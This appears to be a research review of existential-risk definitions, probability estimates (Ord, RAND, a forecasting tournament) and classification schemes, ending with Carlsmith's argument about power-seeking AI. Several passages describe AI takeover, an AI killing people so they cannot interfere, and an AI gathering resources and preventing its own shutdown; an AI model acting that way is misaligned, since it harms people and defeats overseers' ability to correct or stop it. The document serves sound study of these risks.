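The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other, so that every future without it would be nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence for this comes from reports of human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light or sound grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave in the same way. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems sensible because all of this is weak evidence about minds that might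 exist in a million years.

*Against Maxipok*, the version of the paper posted on an online forum, also argues that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If one group uses its share superbly and others waste theirs, the total value can fall anywhere between worthless and ideal, and a small change in the shares changes it. This argument is strong when there are only a few groups. A commenter on the forum pointed out that with very many groups it may support the opposite conclusion, because the differences would average out. Most futures would then be worth about the same, and the main task would again be to survive until the division.

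Other commenters defended maxipok itself. One argued that a rule of thumb cannot be false and should be judged by whether it gives good advice more often than its rivals do. One failure, such as the world government case, doesn't settle that. The same commenter suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that steer humanity away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value that was possible. Most harmful lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes, which maxipok already covers. There is no direct evidence for or against this claim. But *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* warns that habits of vocabulary can turn rules of thumb into unexamined assumptions, and "existential" invites people to think in all-or-nothing terms.

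If losses are measured against the expected future, as Greaves measures them, MacAskill's pessimism about the value of survival means that fewer events count as existential catastrophes. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 but the expected future is worth only 5. A permanent regime worth 2 would lose 98% of the value of the best possible future but only 60% of the expected value. At a threshold of 90%, it would therefore not be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's standard.

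Maxipok has a practical advantage that does not depend on these estimates. As a commenter observed, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals would avoid that difficulty by postponing permanent choices. For example, a treaty on who owns resources in space could expire unless governments voted to renew it.

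## The risks usually counted, and how likely they are thought to be

To decide which dangers to prepare for, a government needs definitions, a list of hazards, and some idea of how likely each one is. Three well-known lists include most of the same hazards but differ over entrenched power.

The first list is the set of chapters in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 volume. The second is from *The Precipice*, where Ord also estimates the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The third comes from RAND, an American policy research organization, whose *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined six hazards for the US government.

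| Risk | Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008 | Ord, 2020, with his estimate | Willis and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Yes | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Supervolcanoes | Yes | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Exploding stars | Yes | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | No |
| Natural pandemics | Yes | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Engineered pandemics | Yes | 1 in 30 | Yes, together with natural ones |
| Nuclear war | Yes | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
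| Climate change | Yes | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Other environmental damage | No | 1 in 1,000 | No |
| AI | Yes | 1 in 10, for misaligned AI | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | Yes | No separate figure | No |
| Totalitarianism | Yes | No separate figure | No |

Ord adds 1 in 50 for other human-made risks and 1 in 30 for unforeseen ones. His total is 1 in 6, and AI accounts for more than half of it. Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together come to about 1 in 10,000. He intends these figures only as orders of magnitude and thinks each could easily be three times too high or too low.

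Ord's book discusses how a permanent world dictatorship might arise but doesn't give it a separate probability. It is presumably included in the 1 in 50. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, from the same Swedish foundation as the 2016 report, has chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction and near-Earth asteroids. It covers AI as part of the topic of military decision-making, and has no chapter on entrenched power or pandemics.

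### The 2022 Act and the RAND assessment

RAND's list began as a legal requirement. In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This covers only extinction, unlike Bostrom's and Ord's definitions.

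A permanent tyranny therefore can't be an existential risk under the Act, but it could be a global catastrophic risk if it set civilization back. RAND's six hazards don't include it. The Act's examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies". RAND took the last to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. The Act also requires a comprehensive list of possible threats, however unlikely, so its wording allowed RAND to include entrenched power.

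Willis and colleagues searched research databases for unclassified studies and summarized them. They asked the same questions about each hazard, including how it could lead to catastrophe, how good the evidence is and how the risk might change over the next decade. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's environment. They looked beyond deaths because a disaster could kill relatively few people and still bring civil society to a halt. Entrenched power was not on their list of hazards, but the method could have handled it, since the loss of control over one's environment would cover much of what is bad about a takeover without deaths.

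The five hazards other than AI could reach global scale in different ways:

- An asteroid about three kilometres across could throw up enough dust to darken the sky and damage ecosystems everywhere.
- A supervolcano would bury the surrounding region in ash. Its sulphur gases would spread through the upper atmosphere and cool the planet, which would cut harvests far from the eruption.
- A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly. Billions more could starve in a nuclear winter.
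- Climate change could push ocean currents or large ecosystems past thresholds at which they shift to a new state. Willis and colleagues report a probability below 1% for warming of more than 4°C, which they think could be catastrophic.
- A pandemic can follow travellers to every country within weeks. Someone designing a pathogen could also try to make it both deadlier and more contagious than natural diseases usually are.

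RAND expects the risk from supervolcanoes to stay constant over the next decade, and the risk from asteroids to stay constant or fall as detection and deflection improve. It expects the risks from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics to rise. Nuclear stockpiles are growing while arms control weakens, greenhouse gases are still accumulating, and advances in biotechnology are making biological weapons easier to build. RAND is less certain about the net change in pandemic risk, because vaccines and disease detection are improving too.

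The assessment is inconsistent about AI. A table in the final chapter marks the risk as increasing, but in the text the team concludes that the uncertainties are too large to judge the change with any confidence. They found little data and little rigorous modelling. The outcome also depends on how people build, use and regulate AI, which can both increase and reduce risk. For example, a system that helps one person design a pathogen may help another design the vaccine.

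Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that amplifies other hazards, because it has no physical force of its own. They also discuss an AI takeover, but as of 2024 they had found no compelling evidence that one could happen within 30 years.

### Estimates from past frequency

Asteroid impacts have one of the best-documented frequencies of any hazard on these lists. Craters show how often large objects have hit the Earth, and telescopes show how many are still in nearby orbits. According to Willis and colleagues, an object 30 metres across, big enough to devastate a city, hits the Earth about once a century, one of 300 metres about every 100,000 years, and one of three kilometres about every 10 million years. The chance of a three-kilometre impact in a given century is therefore about 1 in 100,000.

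The geological record of very large eruptions is less complete. RAND's figure of about one every 15,000 years gives a chance of about 1 in 150 per century.

But a record of eruptions shows only how often they happen. Ord estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of an existential catastrophe caused by a supervolcano. Combined with RAND's eruption rate, this implies that about one such eruption in 67 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Geologists can't supply that fraction. People lived through the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, but they didn't depend on power grids or a world food trade. So even the estimates with the best evidence behind them include a guess about whether civilization would recover.

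### The survival record

Humanity's own age gives a limit on all natural risks at once, including those nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Suppose that natural extinction occurs at a constant rate μ per year. The probability of surviving for at least t years is then

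P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

where T is the total lifespan of the species. If the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, μt would be 200,000 ÷ 14,000, or about 14.3. The chance of surviving this long would be e^(−14.3), which is about 0.0000006, or 1 in 1.6 million. Our existence would be an extraordinary fluke, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true risk is almost certainly lower.

At a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, μt is about 2.3 and the chance of surviving is about 1 in 10, so they think the true risk is probably lower than this too. Based on the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, the corresponding limit is 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. These are upper limits, and the actual risk could be far smaller.

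One objection is that only a species that has survived can do this calculation, so a long record may reflect only luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that a high extinction rate would make a long record unlikely even among survivors. If most human-like species died out within a few thousand years, the few that developed science would mostly be those that did so unusually fast, and their history would be shorter than ours.

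In the simplest of the paper's models, correcting for this effect raises the strictest limit by about a fifth and less than doubles the others. The answer fails if science always takes nearly the same time to develop, roughly as long as humanity has existed. The paper argues that this is implausible because biological and cultural change depends so much on chance.

The calculation works only for dangers that have not grown since prehistory. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Applying the same formula to that period, at the 1-in-10 level, rules out only annual extinction risks above about 3%, a limit too high to be of much use. Even natural disease is borderline, since aircraft now carry infections between continents in hours. Humanity has no record of surviving AGI, or a world government with the technology to watch everyone.

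### Estimates from judgment

Estimates for AI and lasting dictatorship are based only on judgment. In the 2008 volume, the economist Bryan Caplan offers a personal guess of 5% for the chance that a world totalitarian regime will arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for misaligned AI is also an opinion, though he supports it with a long argument.

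Willis and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 559 machine learning researchers estimated the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. The median answer was 5%, the same as in an identical survey in 2016, while a similar one in 2019 had given 2%. But the question didn't specify a date, and researchers who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

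The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve such judgments by having 169 people argue about them in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some were specialists in particular hazards or in existential risk generally. Others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events over a few months or years.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of experts or of superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, they scored long-range forecasts partly on how well participants predicted each other's answers.

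The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people remained. These were the median probabilities for the period up to 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
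| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament* points out that four months of argument did not bring the experts and superforecasters together, though the organizers had hoped it would. The experts' median probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and a hundred times theirs for an engineered pathogen.

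There are reasons to doubt both groups, neither of which had a record of predicting unprecedented events. Willis and colleagues note that many of the experts had studied existential risk, and people may enter that field because they are already worried. Superforecasters earned their reputations on ordinary short-term questions, where it is usually right to assume that things will go on much as before.

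Both groups thought nuclear war much more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* explains that, to end humanity, a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Fallout alone would probably not do that. Willis and colleagues cite a 1976 estimate by the physicist Bernard Feld that a ground-level explosion with a megaton of fission yield would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometres. Covering all the land on Earth would take 60,000 such weapons. World stockpiles once reached about 70,000 warheads, but most were far less powerful.

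An AI takeover without mass killing would meet neither of the tournament's definitions. The AI figures in the table therefore exclude some of what Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covers, and they do not measure the risk of entrenched power.

### What later checks changed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts.

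The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to the scores that AI systems later achieved on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
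| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Events with a 9% probability sometimes happen, so one such result would prove little. If the tests were independent, the chance of all three results would be about 1 in 43 by the experts' figures and 1 in 740 by the superforecasters'. But a better language model tends to do better on all three tests, so this looks more like one mistake about the pace of progress than three separate ones.

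The mistake weakens the superforecasters' low figures for AI to the extent that those figures assumed slow progress. It doesn't show that the experts' 3% was right, because test scores are evidence of AI's abilities rather than of whether it will kill people. RAND's conclusion about the next 30 years also depends on how fast AI improves. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its medians are best read as a record of what informed people believed in 2022.

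In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a successor, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its 339 members come from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and they answer questions about the future of AI roughly once a month. Frequent forecasts should expose errors sooner than a single tournament can. But the panel covers only AI, so it does not update the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics.

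### Whether the numbers can be compared

Willis and colleagues chose not to centre their assessment on probabilities, although the Act asks for expert estimates of the combined risk over 30 years. They argue that the evidence on some hazards is too thin, and that formal methods of questioning experts would not make up for this. They also object to comparing estimates for different hazards. Someone who sees an asteroid figure based on craters and orbits in the same column as an AI figure based on opinion may assume they are equally well founded.

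Willis and colleagues found estimates of the risk of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. The mathematician Martin Hellman puts the risk at around 1% a year, with a range from 0.3% to 3%. Over 77 years, roughly the time from the tournament to 2100, his central figure compounds to 54%, and the ends of his range to about 21% and 90%.

RAND's alternative is to describe step by step how each disaster could unfold. Analysts can then see which steps they understand poorly and where someone could intervene. It also helps when hazards overlap. If a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen, the deaths could count under AI or pandemics, and adding up separate estimates might count them twice.

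The best reply is that governments compare these risks anyway whenever they divide a budget. If officials don't state their estimates, nobody can check them, and people who disagree about spending may not discover whether they disagree about the odds or about what matters.

Rough figures can also settle some comparisons. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by AI is the lower of the two, yet it is more than 30 times the upper limit of 1 in 8,700 for natural extinction per century. Someone who thinks natural hazards are the greater threat to human survival has to believe that even the more sceptical group's estimate for AI is at least 30 times too high.

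The figures can't settle closer comparisons. Experts thought AI more likely than nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity, while superforecasters thought the opposite, so which to prioritize depends on which group one trusts. Neither RAND nor the tournament estimated the risk of entrenched power, so a government that set its priorities from these numbers would in effect treat the probability of a lasting world dictatorship as zero. It would have no better evidence for doing so than Caplan had for his estimate of 5%.

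## Sorting the risks by origin, by course and by outcome

A risk's probability may help a government decide how much to spend on it. To decide what to spend the money on, officials also need to know what could start a disaster, how it would grow and what kind of world it would leave. Researchers have sorted the risks by each of these. Misaligned AI and entrenched power usually fall into different groups by origin, but they can fall into the same group by outcome.

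### By origin

The 2008 volume that Bostrom and Ćirković edited divides risks into those from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. The chapter on AI comes under unintended consequences, along with climate change, because developers don't want an AI that works against them. The chapter on totalitarianism comes under hostile acts, along with nuclear war and terrorism, because a dictator intends to stay in power.

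Other hazards fit these categories less well. Pandemics come under unintended consequences, although plagues struck long before modern travel or laboratories. Nuclear war comes under hostile acts, although a faulty warning system could start one. A single hazard can have several origins, which call for different precautions. The threat of retaliation may deter an attacker, for example, but it doesn't make warning systems more reliable.

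*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the risks more finely. It sorts all but the natural risks by how many people it takes to set off the disaster, and by whether those people foresee or intend the harm.

| | Nobody involved foresees the harm | They foresee it but don't intend it | They intend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people | Unseen risk | Accident risk | Malicious risk |
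| Many people | Latent risk | Commons risk | Conflict risk |

The line between few and many people is somewhere around 100,000 to a million. Global warming began as a latent risk, because people burned fossil fuels for decades before they understood the effect on the climate. It is now partly a commons risk, because countries know about the damage but fail to act together.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg classify an AI that kills everyone as an unseen risk, because in 2020 they knew of no learning algorithm that could behave this way. AI companies now test their own models for misaligned behavior, so "accident" arguably fits better. The label matters because a government can do little about unseen risks beyond promoting general caution and looking out for new dangers. It can also reduce the risk of accidents by requiring fail-safe designs or insurance, or by banning the technology. If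 several companies see the danger but each carries on for fear of falling behind the others, the problem also resembles a commons risk, although those usually involve far more people.

The scheme covers only extinction, so it leaves out tyrannies that people survive. If it were extended to include them, a coup by a small group would presumably count as a malicious risk, and a war of world conquest as a conflict risk. But "malicious" is a poor description of rulers who believe they are doing good. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* describes a hypothetical world government that is intolerant and acts on mistaken religious or ethical convictions. The founders of such a government would intend to rule but wouldn't consider the result harmful.

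Classifications that cover only AI risks also separate misaligned AI from lock-in. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, distinguishes malicious use, races to build AI, accidents within organizations, and rogue AIs, meaning systems that people can no longer control. It places the concentration of power under malicious use, next to bioterrorism. It also puts the deliberate release of a dangerous AI there, so human intent determines the category even when the AI does the damage.

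The AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2024, collects risks from dozens of earlier lists. The first version had 777 entries. For each entry, the researchers record whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the harm arises before or after the AI's deployment. Only the first of these criteria separates a dictator who uses AI to hold on to power from an AI that seizes power for itself, because both act intentionally and both would probably act after deployment.

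The 2008 volume classifies misaligned AI as an unintended risk, based on the developers' intentions alone. The Repository's categories also allow for an AI's intentions, so a takeover that the developers did not intend can still count as deliberate on the AI's part.

### By course

Risks with different origins can do their damage in the same way. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes a disaster by the critical system it damages, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the reason people fail to prevent or limit it. A critical system, such as the cells of the body or the food supply, is one whose disruption could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Damage can spread through air and water, through transport and digital networks, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms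 and ideologies.

In an asteroid catastrophe, people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid, the impact spreads dust through the atmosphere, and the food system fails for lack of sunlight. A way to produce food without sunlight would also help after a supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear war, so a government that studied each hazard separately might underestimate its value.

Avin and colleagues apply their scheme to eight scenarios. Only one, weaponized AI, involves AI, and none involves entrenched power. A misaligned AI would fit fairly easily, since it could spread through digital networks and shut down power plants or hospitals. Prevention might fail much as it did before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, when the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. A takeover that leaves everyone fed and healthy is much harder to place. The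 new rulers' control could spread through an ideology or a digital network, but it need not damage any system people need to survive.

After a disaster's origin, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg consider how it grows to a global scale. It is "large" if the damage is already global before anyone can respond. It has "leverage" if it grows in a few big steps, and it is "cascading" if it grows in many smaller ones.

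They then ask how the disaster could finish off the last survivors. It might be everywhere at once (ubiquity), people might carry it with them (vector), or someone might deliberately hunt them down (agency). Alternatively, the survivors might die out later because their environment can no longer support them (habitat) or because society has lost an ability it needs (capability). They give five examples:

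| Disaster | Origin | Growth | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid strike causes a long winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war and a nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional war turns nuclear and civilization never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
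| An AI kills people so that they can't interfere with its aims | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The AI gets its leverage from a sudden improvement in its algorithm. If it improved in many quick steps instead, the risk would be cascading. The final stage is particularly dangerous because an intelligent adversary can anticipate people's plans for survival. For example, an AI could search for the sealed shelters that may protect people from a virus.

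Parts of the scheme also apply to entrenched power. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that leverage is more common in systems designed to concentrate power or control, which are the systems a usurper would look for. One of their examples of a capability risk is a society whose structure prevents it from adapting to new circumstances. A rigid world regime might be such a society if it later failed to cope with a plague. Under this scheme, however, only the eventual extinction would count as the catastrophe, not the centuries of tyranny before it.

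The point of separating the stages is to find the best place to intervene. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that a catastrophe begins, g is the probability that it then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Suppose c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%. Then p is 0.1%. Lowering c by one percentage point reduces p by a tenth, while lowering e by one point reduces it by a fifth. Halving any of the three halves p, so the question is which of them people can halve most cheaply. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100% and hard to change, so money is better spent on deflection and food supplies.

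For entrenched power, e could instead stand for the probability that nobody can ever undo the takeover. A government could then try to prevent coups, to stop a coup while its leaders controlled only a few ministries, or to preserve some means of removing the new rulers. This simple change would let the scheme cover lasting tyranny even if nobody died.

### Whether lists of hazards miss combinations

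Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate compound risk with the deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 runway collision of two aircraft in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion prevented aircraft from using separate routes for taxiing and takeoff. A list with separate entries for terrorism and runway collisions would not show how one contributed to the other.

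Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, make this objection to much of the research on existential risk. They think researchers have concentrated on single events that could destroy humanity directly. Slower combinations of social, technical and natural failures could have the same result, and might be more likely. They also worry that an easy technical fix for one hazard, such as faster vaccine production, could give politicians an excuse to avoid harder reforms. Their alternative is another product:

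existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard here has to be external, a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the extent of contact between the two. For example, a computer worm is a hazard, a flaw in widely used software is a vulnerability, and the number of power plants running that software is part of the exposure. The formula shows that people can reduce a risk without changing the hazard, though it is not much use for calculation because nobody has a unit for vulnerability.

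A misaligned AI and a would-be dictator are different hazards, but they could exploit the same vulnerability. Either could take control of an army of autonomous weapons that obeys whoever controls its software. The word "external" describes neither hazard very well, since both would grow out of the institutions they threaten. Liu and colleagues also point out that AI surveillance could help the authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic and help a totalitarian regime target its opponents. A list that treats engineered pandemics and tyranny as separate entries would not show this connection.

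Ord accounts for such connections with risk factors. He guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if people could be sure that the great powers would not go to war. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is about 1 in 60, far more than the 1 in 1,000 he gives for nuclear war itself. This 1 in 60 is already part of his total, because war does much of its damage by making other disasters more likely, for instance by encouraging countries to develop dangerous weapons. A dictatorship can also be a risk factor, even if it eventually falls, because it might hide the start of an epidemic or refuse to cooperate on AI safety.

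The schemes that sort risks by course only partly meet the objection. Combining Avin and colleagues' categories in ways nobody has studied may reveal dangers that no list contains. But each of their eight scenarios starts from a single named threat, and they had difficulty fitting failures of prevention into the same grid as the other two features. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss risk factors but admit that their analysis leaves out interactions between risks.

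Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe how some risks combine. In one example, competition leads an AI company to spend less on security, someone steals its system, and the thief uses it to cause harm. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues look at what the global system as a whole contributes to the danger.

### By outcome

*Existential Risks* sorts catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly. In a crunch, people survive but never develop into a "posthuman" civilization, one with abilities far beyond ours. In a shriek, such a civilization arises but achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, it arises and then gradually loses almost everything of value.

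Both risks appear more than once in this scheme. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put a "badly programmed superintelligence", meaning an AI far more intelligent than people, fourth. In his example, someone asks the AI to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. But a "flawed superintelligence" that takes over and carries out its faulty goals is a shriek, as is the next entry, a repressive totalitarian world regime.

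Bostrom adds that a small group could create such a regime by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals. The two neighbouring entries therefore describe almost the same events, in which a superintelligence takes over and shapes the future according to bad goals. They differ in whether the programmers chose those goals by mistake or the owners chose them on purpose.

A world government can also cause a crunch. Bostrom imagines one run by a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that uses surveillance or mind control to stay in power and stop technological progress. He compares this scenario to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He thought crunches were much less likely than bangs but gave shrieks a substantial probability.

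In 2013 Bostrom replaced these classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. The new dividing line is technological maturity, his term for near-maximal productivity and control over nature. Under permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilization might collapse permanently, collapse and recover in an endless cycle, or stop advancing because a stable global regime blocks new technology.

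In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity but gets little of value from it and can't correct this. It may never use its technology well, or it may use it well at first but in a way that is bound to deteriorate. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them, perhaps to hostile aliens. Bostrom thinks people today can reduce that risk only by helping humanity reach maturity in good condition.

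The new classes match the old ones only roughly. A wasteful race to colonize space counted as a whimper in 2002, but in 2013 it counted as flawed realization because the way humanity reached maturity had made the decline unavoidable.

Whether an AI that killed everyone would count as extinction or as a flawed realization depends partly on whether the AI counts as humanity's successor. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, and one of his examples of flawed realization is a world in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological intelligence. On this reading, an AI takeover that killed every human would be a flawed realization if the AI went on to build an advanced but worthless civilization. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom classified a similar AI as a bang.

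Sorting risks by outcome depends partly on values. Bostrom defines extinction and stagnation by facts about survival and technology, but classifying a future as a flawed realization requires a judgement about what a good future would contain.

Ord's *The Precipice* has only three classes, based on the kind of world the future is locked into: one without humans (extinction), one without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or one with civilization in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). This use of "locked in" is very broad, since it covers even extinction. Lock-in of rulers, values or institutions leads mainly to dystopia.

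The EA Forum's entry on dystopia explains how Ord divides dystopias according to how many of those living in them want them:

- Nobody wants an undesired dystopia. The writer Scott Alexander imagines a society in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks the rules. All of them hate the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop.
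- Some people want an enforced dystopia and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
- Most want a desired dystopia. People might hand over more and more of life to digital minds until no conscious being was left, while the machines went on insisting that all was well.

Entrenched power normally leads to an enforced dystopia, although rulers who could change people's beliefs might turn it into a desired one. An AI takeover that left some people alive would also lead to an enforced dystopia if the AI counted as one of those living under the system, or to an undesired one if only people counted.

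### The two risks side by side

The table places both risks in each scheme. Italics mark placements that go beyond what the makers of the scheme wrote.

| Scheme | Misaligned AI | Entrenched power | Same group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | | | |
| 2008 volume | Unintended consequences | Hostile acts | No |
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | Rogue AIs | Malicious use | No |
| AI Risk Repository | *AI, intentional, after deployment* | *Human, intentional, after deployment* | On intent and timing only |
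| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, origin | Unseen, *or now accident* | *Malicious or conflict* | No |
| **Course** | | | |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, growth | Leverage or cascading | *Leverage* | Often |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, final stage | Agency | *Capability, if it ends in extinction* | No |
| Avin and colleagues | *Damage to vital services through digital networks* | *No clear place* | No |
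| Liu and colleagues | *The AI is the hazard* | *The ruler is the hazard* | Different hazards, some shared vulnerabilities |
| **Outcome** | | | |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Bang or shriek | Crunch or shriek | If both are shrieks |
| Bostrom, 2013 | *Extinction or flawed realization* | Permanent stagnation *or flawed realization* | If both are flawed realizations |
| Ord | *Extinction or unrecoverable dystopia* | Unrecoverable dystopia | If people survive the AI |

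The two risks have different origins, but their possible outcomes partly overlap. An AI takeover might kill everyone, while a regime might hold technology at today's level, and these outcomes have little in common. But either risk could also lead to a technologically advanced world that nobody can steer towards anything better. A regime that depended on powerful AI would be more likely to produce such a world than one that banned new technology, so the overlap should grow as rulers come to rely on AI.

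Another of Bostrom's shrieks is hard to sort by origin. In it, scientists copy a person's mind into a computer, and the copy makes itself more and more intelligent, takes over the world and stops anyone else from doing the same. The copy is both a human usurper and a superhuman machine, and its takeover could be either one person's hostile act or an unintended result of the research.

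## Misaligned AI as a catastrophic risk

All of these schemes assume that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. The classic argument for this assumption comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organization. Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability.

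The argument is about power, meaning anything that helps an agent achieve a wide range of aims, such as money, computers or political influence. Suppose a company tells an AI system to win as many customers as possible. More money and computers would help it do this, and being switched off would stop it. An AI that plans well may therefore have a reason to gather resources and prevent a shutdown, even though nobody asked it to and it is not hostile to anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that power-seeking is not inevitable, because it depends on the system's objective and constraints.

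Carlsmith thinks power-seeking makes misaligned AI different from most dangerous technology. Radioactive fallout is hard to clean up, but unlike a power-seeking AI, it doesn't work against the people trying to contain it. An AI that malfunctions without seeking power can also do a lot of harm, but people are more likely to stop it in time because it won't resist them.

### Six premises

The premises concern AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from power over people. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, lacks this understanding because it models only the board. A system could have all three properties without being an AGI.

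| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment: systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
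| Harm: some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that everything above it in the table has already happened. The 40% for disempowerment, for example, is the chance that humanity loses power if misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying all six probabilities gives about 5%.

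Carlsmith did not put much weight on the result. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

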